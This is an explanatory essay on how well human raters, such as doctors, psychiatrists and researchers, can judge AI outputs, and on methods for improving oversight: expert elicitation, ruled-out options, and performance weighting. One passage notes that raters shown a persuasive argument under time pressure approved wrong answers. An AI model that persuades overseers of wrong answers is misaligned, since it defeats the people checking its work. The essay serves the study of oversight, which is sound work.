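Doctors have medical knowledge that most raters lack, and several studies have compared them directly with models. In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical conversation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 scenarios with about 48,000 grading criteria. GPT-4.1 graded the answers and agreed with doctors' assessments about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

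In tests from September 2024, doctors who wrote answers unaided scored lowest, but doctors who edited a model's answer could improve it. By April 2025, unedited answers from two newer models, GPT-4.1 and o3, outscored doctors. The editing result is more useful for thinking about raters, because a doctor who improves an answer has noticed an error or omission in it, even if the doctor would have written a worse answer from scratch.

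OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot, so the comparison may favor models. GPT-4.1 was also grading its own answers. Length may also inflate scores, because completeness is one of the five things HealthBench grades and a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. Length may matter less when people rate answers as a whole. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a study of diabetes advice, longer answers did not get detectably higher or lower scores for overall quality. The only clear effect of length was that raters found clinicians' longer answers less empathetic.

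A harder version, HealthBench Professional, followed in April 2026. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8, and Grok 4.20 36.1.

OpenAI built this test too and ran its own models on it, but the choice of questions probably did not favor those models. About a third of the questions came from doctors who were trying to expose models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appeared 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would have.

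Doctors can do badly on a test whose standards come from doctors because writing an answer and judging one are different tasks. A doctor answering a question about a drug may forget to ask about kidney disease, while a doctor deciding what a good answer should contain remembers it. In 355 of the examples, three doctors independently named the sources an answer should cite. The clinicians' version of ChatGPT cited those sources more often than the doctors who wrote answers did.

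These results show that the model writes better answers than the doctor, but they cannot show whether the doctor can tell good answers from bad. If the doctors who set a criterion had the wrong dose in mind, the benchmark would penalize a model that gave the right one. Detecting such errors in judgment requires ground truth that doesn't come from the judges, such as the answer keys in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

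The same problem affects the tests run before the clinicians' product launched, in which doctors reviewed 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. The value of those approvals depends on how often the same doctors would approve an unsafe or inaccurate response. OpenAI could estimate this by slipping responses with known errors into the sample.

Doctors still judge models' medical answers. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, and the company turns their feedback into grading criteria. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 practicing physicians compared answers from four AI tools without knowing which tool wrote each answer. The questions included 620 that doctors had asked during their work.

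HealthBench grades medical answers on communication as well as accuracy, but a doctor's view of whether an explanation is clear or kind is only indirect evidence of how patients would take it. A high score for explaining a treatment's side effects also doesn't give a model or a doctor the authority to decide whether a patient should accept them.

A rater's expertise can also be too narrow for the question. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes results from TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems with verifiable answers. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, but experts in neighboring specialties would need much longer. GPT-6 Astra, working with ordinary research tools, got 98% of the answers right for less than $3 each. Almost anyone could grade those answers with an answer key, but without one, a physicist from a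 neighboring specialty would have to redo days of work or take the answer on trust.

### Experts choosing between research proposals

Models do worse at some judgments that have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers were assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

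Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with "strong" confidence after discussion. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. After they limited how often any proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained.

Scores for the same proposals from researchers who had not been in that discussion provided an estimate of how well people do. These researchers gave the "correct" proposal the higher score 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where one of them had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, but only 48% when set to use little reasoning. Every other model scored within the range that chance could explain. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

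Some of the models' errors came from judging proposals by how well they answered the original question. Researchers and models were both instructed not to focus on this, but models often did when both proposals addressed the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. If that figure and its overall accuracy of 60% come from the same test conditions, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, well below chance. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

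The human lead has also been shown only on comparisons about which researchers were confident, and people may have no advantage over models on the rest. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another on 53% of pairs, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards across all confidence levels. Only judgments made with strong confidence after discussion did clearly better than chance, at 68%, and requiring a two-point difference in scores raised agreement further. The benchmark therefore leaves out the many comparisons on which one researcher's judgment barely predicted another's.

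In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader raised the related objection that the researchers could discuss their judgments and the models could not, so the comparison does not support the claim that models judge worse than researchers in general. A team member accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion.

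Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE to see which ones led to useful research, so a model that disagreed with the researchers and was right would lose points, as it would on HealthBench. TASTE therefore measures how well a model predicts what experts prefer, and provides much weaker evidence about which proposals are better.

In the recorded discussions, judgments of which project was "better" depended on both predictions and priorities. About 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. Experiments could settle many of the factual disagreements, but some disagreements about weighting would remain even if everyone knew how each project would turn out.

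Models do much better at research when experimental results can settle the question. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments for each of eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them. Twenty-four human experts attempted the same problems, with at least two on each. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it could reach the same score with less than half the computing time for experiments. Models in this test could learn from each result before planning the next experiment, whereas TASTE required a verdict on an untried plan.

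Choosing what to study seems to be harder for models than working out how to study it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but were far behind on concrete approaches. Like TASTE's standard, this one has the weakness that a good idea nobody pursued would count as a miss.

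### Why a worse author can be a useful judge

The capability gap therefore varies in size and growth rate from task to task. It can be wide for a physics calculation and narrow or even reversed for a choice of research question. In ordinary office work, employers may still see shortcomings easily. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The people who assign such work also decide what counts as good enough, so their position is close to that of the designers in the extension role.

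Even on a single question, the gap between a rater and a model in producing answers does not determine the gap in judging them. Suppose a model gives the right dose of a drug 90% of the time, while a doctor working alone would give it 60% of the time. When shown the model's answer, the doctor approves 95% of correct doses and 30% of wrong ones. The effect of the doctor's verdict on the odds that the dose is right depends on these approval rates, not on the doctor's 60%. An approval multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, and raises the probability from 90% to about 97%. A rejection multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.70, or 1/14, and lowers the probability from 90% to about 39%.

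Raters can also misjudge answers to questions that they could answer themselves with more time. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, people with enough time wrote the answer key. But when similar people had three minutes and read a persuasive argument, their approval was evidence that the answer was wrong. A developer deciding whether to keep doctors as raters therefore needs to measure how often they approve wrong answers from the current model. Testing whether doctors or the model write better answers does not measure this.

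## Changing who is asked and what they are asked

If raters approve too many wrong answers, a developer can look for better raters or ask questions that raters are better able to answer. Risk analysts have long done both. They often need a number that nobody has measured, such as how many patients with a rare disease would recover on the usual treatment, so they have specialists estimate it through a fixed procedure called structured expert elicitation.

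### How risk analysts question experts

Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, explain the procedure for clinical trials in rare diseases, which have too few patients for data alone to settle much. They recommend 10 to 20 experts with varied viewpoints, preferably not involved in the trial. They also advise recording why people decline, because those eager to take part may have stronger opinions about the treatment.

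Experience and reputation are poor guides to who will estimate well. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked 123 experts at six workshops on subjects such as public health and weed ecology to predict how well they and their colleagues would do on factual questions. Their self-ratings closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, but the colleagues' ratings had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy in any of the workshops. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, had 76 people forecast conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of coral-eating starfish. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy.

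Each workshop used only five to ten questions, so luck must have affected individual scores a good deal and could have hidden a moderate relationship. Most participants also had relevant training, and knowing the subject at all still seems to help. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, experts were more accurate than laypeople, including those who were good with numbers. On the reef questions, the averages of groups of five to nine people were usually more accurate than the median individual, and averaging all 58 people who stayed to the end did no better than a typical small group. For a developer, these results suggest hiring several pharmacists rather than searching for the most eminent one.

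Elicitation protocols ask for more than a best guess. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, each expert gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and two quartiles. These last three are quantiles, values that the unknown number has a stated chance of falling below (50% for the median, 25% and 75% for the quartiles). The IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", usually asks four questions about each quantity:

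1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

Suppose a pharmacist's best estimate for a dose is 10 milligrams, and the pharmacist is 60% confident that the right dose is between 6 and 16. To compare this with other answers, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end of the range by 80/60, which gives an 80% interval of about 4.7 to 18 milligrams. The pharmacist sees this interval and can change it.

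Two pharmacists may both answer "10 milligrams" when one might be astonished by 12 and the other might consider 30 possible. Asking for intervals reveals this difference, and the intervals can be checked, because 80% intervals should contain the truth about 80% of the time. Asking for the extremes first is meant to stop experts from fixing on a best guess and then adding a little on each side.

Experts' intervals are nevertheless usually too narrow. On the reef questions, the median participant's 80% intervals contained the truth 69% of the time. The COVID-19 experts' 75% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes, and laypeople were even more overconfident.

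### What discussion adds

Protocols differ most in how they let experts influence one another. In the Delphi method, experts answer in rounds and see one another's answers in between, often anonymously and without meeting. In SHELF, experts first answer alone, then meet, compare answers and agree on one distribution. The facilitator asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so they can agree on a distribution without sharing a belief. In IDEA, experts see anonymous charts of everyone's first answers, discuss why the answers differ, and then answer again in private. The analyst averages the second answers.

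The private first round stops experts from copying the most senior person's answer. Discussion can lead to the same copying later, but it also exposes misunderstandings. One participant in the reef study first estimated starfish density at 60 per survey tow, apparently confusing it with figures for coral cover. During the discussion, the participant corrected this to 0.6, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

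In a study by Hemming and colleagues, 36 of the 44 people who changed any best estimates after discussion became more accurate overall. The typical group's 80% intervals contained the truth 69% of the time before discussion and 77% after. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without discussion, so a second look at the questions may explain some of the gain.

Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, had three specialists in motor neuron disease answer ten questions with known answers, first alone and then together under SHELF. The distributions they agreed on did better than two kinds of average of their individual distributions on two of three measures. One specialist's individual answers were far from the others' on the four questions that asked for a number per 100,000 people instead of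 a percentage, and the specialists' views moved closer together once they could talk. But the sample was very small, and these specialists too had seen the questions before.

### What one click leaves out

A rater who clicks on answer A reports only that A seems better than B. If the question is about a drug dose, the developer cannot tell whether the rater was sure, guessed, or thought the patient was a child. Eliciting dose intervals from pharmacists would show whether A's dose lies inside them, how far the pharmacists disagree, and whether someone misread the question.

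Elicitation would also be far too slow for most training data, such as the 33,000 or so ranked prompts behind InstructGPT. Jiang and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for the elicitation, and they find that 15 minutes of discussion is generally enough for two quantities. A developer could more realistically use elicitation for a small test set or a single important number, such as the proportion of approved dosage answers that are wrong.

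Hemming and colleagues point out that structured protocols are also restricted to questions of fact. They can be used to ask what percentage of a community would find a phrase offensive, which a survey could check, but not whether a patient should accept the side effects of a treatment. But some judgments of quality can be turned into questions of fact. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* describes groups that use IDEA to assess research papers and predict which of their findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the work.

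All of this helps experts report what they know and how unsure they are, but it cannot supply knowledge they lack. If every pharmacist on the panel learned an outdated dose, their intervals will center on it.

### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

The easiest change for a developer is to keep the rating form and hire better-qualified raters. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such raters would agree with one another. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote 360 responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. Three certified psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm. They had a written description of each score and 90 minutes of joint training, and they did not know which model had written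 each response.

Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). An ICC of 0.3 means that about 30% of the variation in scores comes from differences between the responses, and the rest from noise and differences between raters. By a common standard, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. The ICCs for the eight qualities ranged from 0.087, for whether a response was clear about the AI's limits, to 0.295, for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICCs only to between 0.223 and 0.556.

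The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm than about most other topics. For responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, a score was on average 0.60 points from the mean of the three scores, compared with 0.46 for responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The paper describes suicide and self-harm as the categories with the most disagreement, but its table shows slightly more for responses that might reinforce hallucinations.

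The ICC figures may overstate the problem for RLHF, which usually relies on comparisons. This version of the ICC counts a rater's consistent strictness as disagreement. If one psychiatrist gave every response a point less than the others, the ICC would fall, but all three would still prefer the same response in every pair. The ICC also falls when most responses deserve similar scores, because there is little real variation to detect. One psychiatrist's harm scores averaged more than 4.7 out of 5, which leaves very little room for differences.

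Comparing pairs of responses would not have fixed the rating of limits, though. One psychiatrist scored 332 of the 360 responses as 2, so they would have had no preference on most pairs. Another spread their scores over 3, 4 and 5.

Interviews explained why the psychiatrists' ratings differed. The stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. They also had different general priorities. The lenient psychiatrist first considered whether a response could hurt someone, and the strict one emphasized the user's culture and circumstances. The third cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat.

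Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are defensible clinical philosophies, and that averaging them produces a score that reflects nobody's judgment. They think more discussion would only press someone to give up a reasonable position. That seems right about whether an AI *should* remind users what it is, which is partly a question of who gets to decide. But the rubric combined that question in one score with whether a response *contains* such a reminder, a factual matter on which the three would probably have agreed almost every time.

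The study shows that qualified raters can disagree this much, which the researchers call an existence proof, but not how much psychiatrists in general disagree. The team chose the three psychiatrists partly for their different specialties and theoretical orientations, which may have increased the disagreement, and all three had trained in the United States. Each scored every response only once, so some of the apparent disagreement could come from individual raters being inconsistent. Less qualified raters did not score the same responses, so psychiatrists may still agree with each other more than crowdworkers would.

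The paper describes 5 as the best score, yet it interprets the strict psychiatrist's high scores on the harm scales as meaning more harm. If 5 was also the best score on those scales, this psychiatrist saw less harm than the others did.

### Splitting the question

Rating correctness and tone separately would keep a medical answer's pleasant tone from outweighing a wrong dose without anyone noticing. The developer could also have pharmacists judge the dose and patients judge whether the explanation is clear and kind. Someone must still decide how much each rating counts, but the designers would make that choice openly instead of leaving it to each rater.

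Raters who score two qualities separately may not judge them separately. The psychiatrists' scores for the severity and likelihood of possible harm had a correlation of 0.91, although a severe harm can be very unlikely. They seem to have formed one overall impression of risk and entered it twice. The correlation between scores for empathy and for clarity about limits was 0.05 for one psychiatrist and 0.90 for another, so the two psychiatrists interpreted the questions differently. Giving the questions to different raters, who never see each other's part of the form, would keep the judgments separate more reliably.

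Criteria written in advance can make each question more concrete, as HealthBench's do. A criterion such as "states the maximum daily dose" leaves less to interpretation than a five-point scale for correctness, even if each point is described. It also commits the rater to a standard before they read an answer that might persuade them to adopt a more favorable one.

Clear criteria are hard to write. The agencies that collect data on the Great Barrier Reef reviewed all 14 forecasting questions for clarity, and two still proved ambiguous when people answered them. IDEA's first round partly tests the wording, and before collecting thousands of ratings, a developer could likewise have a few raters apply new criteria and explain their differences. Criteria also cover only what their writers thought to ask, and if the writers made a mistake, raters will repeat it more consistently when the criteria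 are precise than when they are vague.

### Letting raters say they cannot judge

Suppose a rater compares two answers to each of 100 questions about doses, knows the correct dose for 40 of them and guesses on the rest. About 70 of the choices will be right. The developer can't tell which choices were guesses, so each one counts as evidence from a rater who is right 70% of the time, with a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If the same rater could answer "cannot judge" and used the option perfectly, the developer would have 40 correct ratings and 60 blanks, and would know which choices to rely on.

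Some elicitations let experts skip questions outside their knowledge. In the one behind *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, experts on African plants and animals could limit their estimates to the species groups and types of land they knew about.

Experienced people may choose a "don't know" option more often. In *Species identification by experts and non-experts*, participants decided whether pairs of bumblebee pictures showed the same species, and those with more years of experience answered "don't know" more often (a correlation of 0.54 among 47 people). The more experienced participants made fewer wrong identifications but possibly fewer right ones too. A developer who pays for each completed rating, or who ranks raters by how many they get right, would penalize this caution.

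The usefulness of a "cannot judge" option depends on how well raters know their own limits. Evidence of overconfidence, such as the confident mistakes in Wen and colleagues' reading task, suggests that they will use it too rarely. For example, a rater who has learned the wrong dose has no reason to choose "cannot judge", because they think they know the right one.

Blanks are also concentrated on the hardest questions, so the reward model can only extrapolate there. The developer should keep the blanks as a record of where the ratings offer no guidance.

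### Ruling answers out

A person who doesn't know the right answer may still know that a particular answer is wrong. A cardiologist, for example, might rule out heart disease in a case they can't diagnose. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgments, even if nobody involved can solve the whole problem.

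Their method uses multiple-choice questions with K options and one specialist for each option. For each question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the option in that specialist's field is correct. If the specialist says yes, the developer has the correct answer; if no, the developer has a ruled-out option, which the paper calls a complementary label.

Let A be the model's accuracy on the questions that produced a ruled-out option. The model can match a ruled-out option only when it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A. It has then chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options. If the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of these, the two coincide with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore

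P(model picks the ruled-out option) = (1 − A)/(K − 1),

and rearranging gives

A = 1 − (K − 1) × P(model picks the ruled-out option).

With four options and a model that picks the ruled-out one 8% of the time, accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.08, or 76%.

The derivation assumes that every wrong option has the same chance of being ruled out. Choosing the specialist at random ensures this, provided that each specialist can answer correctly about their own option. Letting raters choose what to rule out would violate this assumption. Suppose the options for a dose are 5, 10, 20 and 5,000 milligrams, and raters always rule out 5,000 as absurd. A model that never picks 5,000 would have an estimated accuracy of 100%, even if it chose at random among the other three.

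Specialists' mistakes also have a large effect on the estimate, because the formula multiplies every match by K − 1. In the example with 76% accuracy, suppose 2% of the ruled-out options are correct, and the model is as accurate on those questions as on the rest. The match rate rises from 8% to about 9.4%, and the estimate falls to about 72%. If a shared misconception leads both the model and the specialist to reject the right answer, the model's error produces no match and the estimate is too high.

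Ruled-out options carry less information than correct answers, so the developer needs more of them. If each question has K options and accuracy is A, the developer needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) ruled-out options to estimate accuracy as precisely as with n correct answers. That is about 3.6 times as many with four options and 76% accuracy, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on standard benchmarks with small OpenAI models. The table compares two accuracy estimates, each averaged over three runs, with the accuracy measured using the full answer key. The first estimate used 300 ruled-out options (120 on GPQA, a small set of graduate-level science questions). The second combined a sample of correct answers with a larger number of ruled-out options, giving more weight to the more precise source.

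| Benchmark | Full answer key | Ruled-out options only | Standard deviation between runs | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 78.0% | 77.0% | 12.5 points | 78.0% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 92.7% | 92.7% | 1.5 points | 91.9% |
| GPQA | 59.5% | 59.2% | 3.8 points | 65.1% |
| MATH | 44.2% | 48.4% | 10.8 points | 44.9% |
| MATH, with written reasoning | 83.9% | 80.4% | 2.8 points | 83.9% |

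The averages are close to the scores from the full answer key, but a single run with only 300 ruled-out options could be off by ten points or more on MMLU-Pro and MATH. The combined estimates vary much less and are within a point of the full-key scores on every benchmark except GPQA.

Two further tests used categories that resemble specialties. On medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, ruled-out options gave an estimate of 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from correct answers. On Japanese financial reports sorted into 16 industries, the gap was larger even with over 3,000 reports: 26.6% from ruled-out options and 21.7% from correct answers.

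They also used the method to improve systems, not just measure them. Two programs that automatically search for good ways to combine language model calls chose among candidates using scores based on ruled-out options. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on all three benchmarks tested. For each program, they tried both the raw rate of avoiding ruled-out options and the corrected accuracy, then reported whichever worked better, which may slightly inflate the results.

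No specialists took part in these experiments. A computer generated the ruled-out options from the answer keys, so they were always wrong and evenly spread. The results confirm the mathematics but don't show how often cardiologists can exclude heart disease from a written description.

The method also needs a problem whose options fall under different people's expertise. Diagnosis is often such a problem, and Yin and colleagues suggest that debugging is too, since the engineers responsible for each part of a product may be able to say that a fault isn't in theirs. Choosing a dose isn't, because nobody specializes in 20 milligrams as opposed to 10. Open-ended research proposals don't fit either, because they have no list of options to divide among experts.

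The formula still produces an estimate when no specialist can rule anything out. If the specialists guess, with each of the K options equally likely to be chosen, including the correct one, the model's answer matches the option they rule out with probability 1/K. The estimated accuracy is then 1 − (K − 1)/K, or 1/K. With four options, the estimate would be 25% regardless of the model's actual accuracy. If the specialists answer "cannot judge" instead, the estimate excludes those questions, and the model's accuracy on them remains unknown.

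## Weighting raters by their record on questions with known answers

Raters differ in how often they are right, so an analyst can test them on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. Neither reputation nor confidence reliably shows which raters to trust.

The mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed the best-known way to weight raters by their record in 1988. Risk analysts use the method, now called the Classical Model, to combine experts' estimates. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as a key aid to decisions during the long volcanic eruption on the island of Montserrat, and list public health and aviation safety among its other uses.

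### From seed questions to weights

The method starts with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2022) suggests that an analyst studying the steel industry might ask experts what fraction of US pig iron Indiana consumed in a certain period.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the standard procedure:

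1. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every seed question and every question of real interest.
2. The analyst counts how often the true answers to the seeds fall where the expert's probabilities imply they should, and converts the counts into a calibration score.
3. The analyst measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are, which gives an information score.
4. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, drops experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off, and takes a weighted average of the remaining distributions.

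The three quantiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, the truth should fall below the 5% quantile 5% of the time, in each of the two middle bins 45% of the time, and above the 95% quantile 5% of the time. Write p for these expected shares and s for the shares observed over N seeds. The analyst computes

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p), summed over the four bins.

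The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the observed shares match the expected ones and grows as they differ more. The calibration score is a p-value, the probability of getting a T at least this large if the expert's probabilities were right. Analysts calculate it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two pharmacists each answer ten seed questions about doses. For the cautious pharmacist, the true doses fall in the four bins 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, so

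T = 20 × (0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln 0.889) ≈ 0.89,

and the calibration score is about 0.83. No expert can do better with ten seeds, because half an answer cannot fall in a bin. For the overconfident pharmacist, the counts are 4, 1, 1 and 4. Eight of the ten true doses lie outside intervals that should contain nine of them, and

T = 20 × (0.8 ln 8 + 0.2 ln 0.222) ≈ 27.3.

The calibration score is then about five in a million.

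Calibration alone would reward experts who know little and give very wide intervals, so the information score rewards narrow ones. For each seed, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains the true answer and every expert's quantiles, and extends it by 10% at each end. If a bin has probability p and covers a fraction r of this range, the information score for that seed is Σ p ln(p/r) over all bins. The expert's overall information score is the average over all seeds.

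Suppose the quantiles and the true dose for one seed run from 5 to 55 milligrams, so the extended range is 0 to 60. The cautious pharmacist's quantiles are 10, 20 and 40 milligrams, and the overconfident pharmacist's are 18, 20 and 22. The table assumes that each pharmacist's average information score equals their score on this seed.

| | Cautious pharmacist | Overconfident pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
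| True doses in each bin | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 4, 1, 1, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.000005 |
| Information score | 0.43 | 2.13 |
| Product | 0.35 | 0.00001 |

The overconfident pharmacist's intervals are much more informative, but the cautious pharmacist still gets about 32,000 times as much weight. Calibration usually affects the weights more than informativeness does, because calibration scores can differ by several orders of magnitude while information scores differ by small factors.

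The analyst chooses the cut-off by trying different values, scoring each resulting average on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keeping the value whose average has the highest product of calibration and information. For each average, the analyst combines the experts' probabilities using their weights. If experts with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give probabilities of 5% and 30% that the right dose exceeds 40 milligrams, the combined probability is 10%.

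Averaging the experts' quantiles tends to produce overconfident distributions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, cite an analysis in which the averaged quantiles had calibration scores below 0.05 in 18 of 33 studies.

### Do the weights beat a plain average?

Organizations such as the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency commissioned those 33 studies between 2006 and 2015. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in all but one of them, but this comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which gave Cooke's weights an advantage.

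Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method on questions that weren't used to set the weights. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Cooke's weights performed better in only nine of 14 studies, which chance could easily explain.

Colson and Cooke object that removing seed questions one at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose two experts put the chance that a coin lands heads at 80% and 20%, and ten tosses have given five heads and five tails. The record supports both experts equally, so a weighted average gives heads a 50% chance. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favor the 80% expert by four to one, and the weighted average gives heads a 68% chance. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the method gives the actual result of each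 removed toss a 32% chance, less than the 50% it would get with all ten tosses included.

In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 studies in half, set the weights on each half and tested them on the other. The weighted average did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, a result at least this strong would occur about 0.5% of the time.

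Colson and Cooke ran a larger test on the 33 later studies. For every possible 80/20 split of a study's seeds, they set the weights on the 80% and tested them on the remaining 20%. The weighted average had the higher combined score in 26 studies (p about 0.001). The typical ratio of its combined score to the other method's was 1.4, down from 3.4 on the original seeds.

Most of the advantage came from narrower distributions. On seed questions not used to set the weights, the weighted average was somewhat less well calibrated than the plain one but contained about twice as much information. A developer who mainly wants to avoid confident mistakes might therefore prefer equal weights. But Colson and Cooke also cite an analysis of 75 million test predictions. In 74% of them, the weighted average's median was closer to the truth than the plain average's, which supports the method by a measure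 other than its own scores.

The benefit varied greatly from study to study. The combined score under weighting was 7.5 times that of a plain average in the best case and 0.44 times in the worst. The best expert's calibration score predicted success (a rank correlation of 0.50), which makes sense because weighting can only help if the panel includes an expert who deserves more weight. The number of experts and the number of seed questions did not predict success.

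Cooke is an author of the main analyses that favor the method. Of two analyses by other researchers, one found a significant advantage for Cooke's weights across 28 studies, and the other found no significant advantage across 40. Colson and Cooke report large discrepancies between those researchers' figures and the ones from the standard software, so coding errors may partly explain the disagreement. In the small study of motor neuron disease by Williams and colleagues, two averages performed worse than group discussion, and one of them used Cooke's weights.

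### Problems with the score

Clemen also asked whether the method encourages experts to report their honest beliefs on each question. The calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, meaning a rule that gives experts their best expected score when they report what they believe. If an expert gives intervals so wide that all ten answers fall in the two middle bins, five in each, the calibration score is 0.55. The expert could raise it to 0.83 by giving quantiles that are far too high on one question and far too low on another, so that one answer lands in each outer bin.

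Cooke defends the full weighting scheme, including the cut-off, by arguing that it gives the right incentives in the long run for a whole set of answers taken together. Cooke also argues that scoring each answer separately can reward the wrong expert. In one example, two forecasters give probabilities of rain between 5% and 95% for 1,000 days. One is perfectly calibrated. For the other, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above 50%. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but gets the better quadratic score (a proper scoring rule), 0.835 to 0.665.

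But the badly calibrated forecaster is surely more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because that forecaster's predictions separate wet days from dry ones without error. A developer who wants to know which of two answers is correct is in much the same position. An analyst who had seen the record could correct the badly calibrated probabilities, but no correction could make the calibrated forecaster's 45% and 55% forecasts more decisive.

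The score is also sensitive to the choice of seeds. Colson and Cooke note that removing one seed can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would require 1,546 judgments. A rater's accuracy is similarly hard to estimate from a few comparisons. A rater who picks the correct output in eight of ten comparisons could plausibly have a true accuracy from 44% to 97%. At 44%, the rater's choices would be weak evidence against the outputs they favor.

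The weights also measure only how raters did relative to one another, so even the best rater may be poorly calibrated. Calleo reanalyzed a study of political violence in which all 15 experts had calibration scores below 0.001. The method still produced a combined distribution, with 98% of the weight on one expert.

### When the seeds share a surprise

The p-value assumes that each seed is a separate test of the expert. Suppose all the seeds are about hospital admissions in different regions during the same winter. If a flu outbreak is unexpectedly severe, most of the true numbers will fall in the experts' upper bins. An expert whose probabilities were reasonable will seem to have made many separate mistakes because of one surprise.

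Calleo simulated experts whose stated probabilities were exactly right and counted how many had calibration scores below 0.05, which should be about 5% of them. The seeds were points on a map, and surprises were more strongly correlated between points that were closer together.

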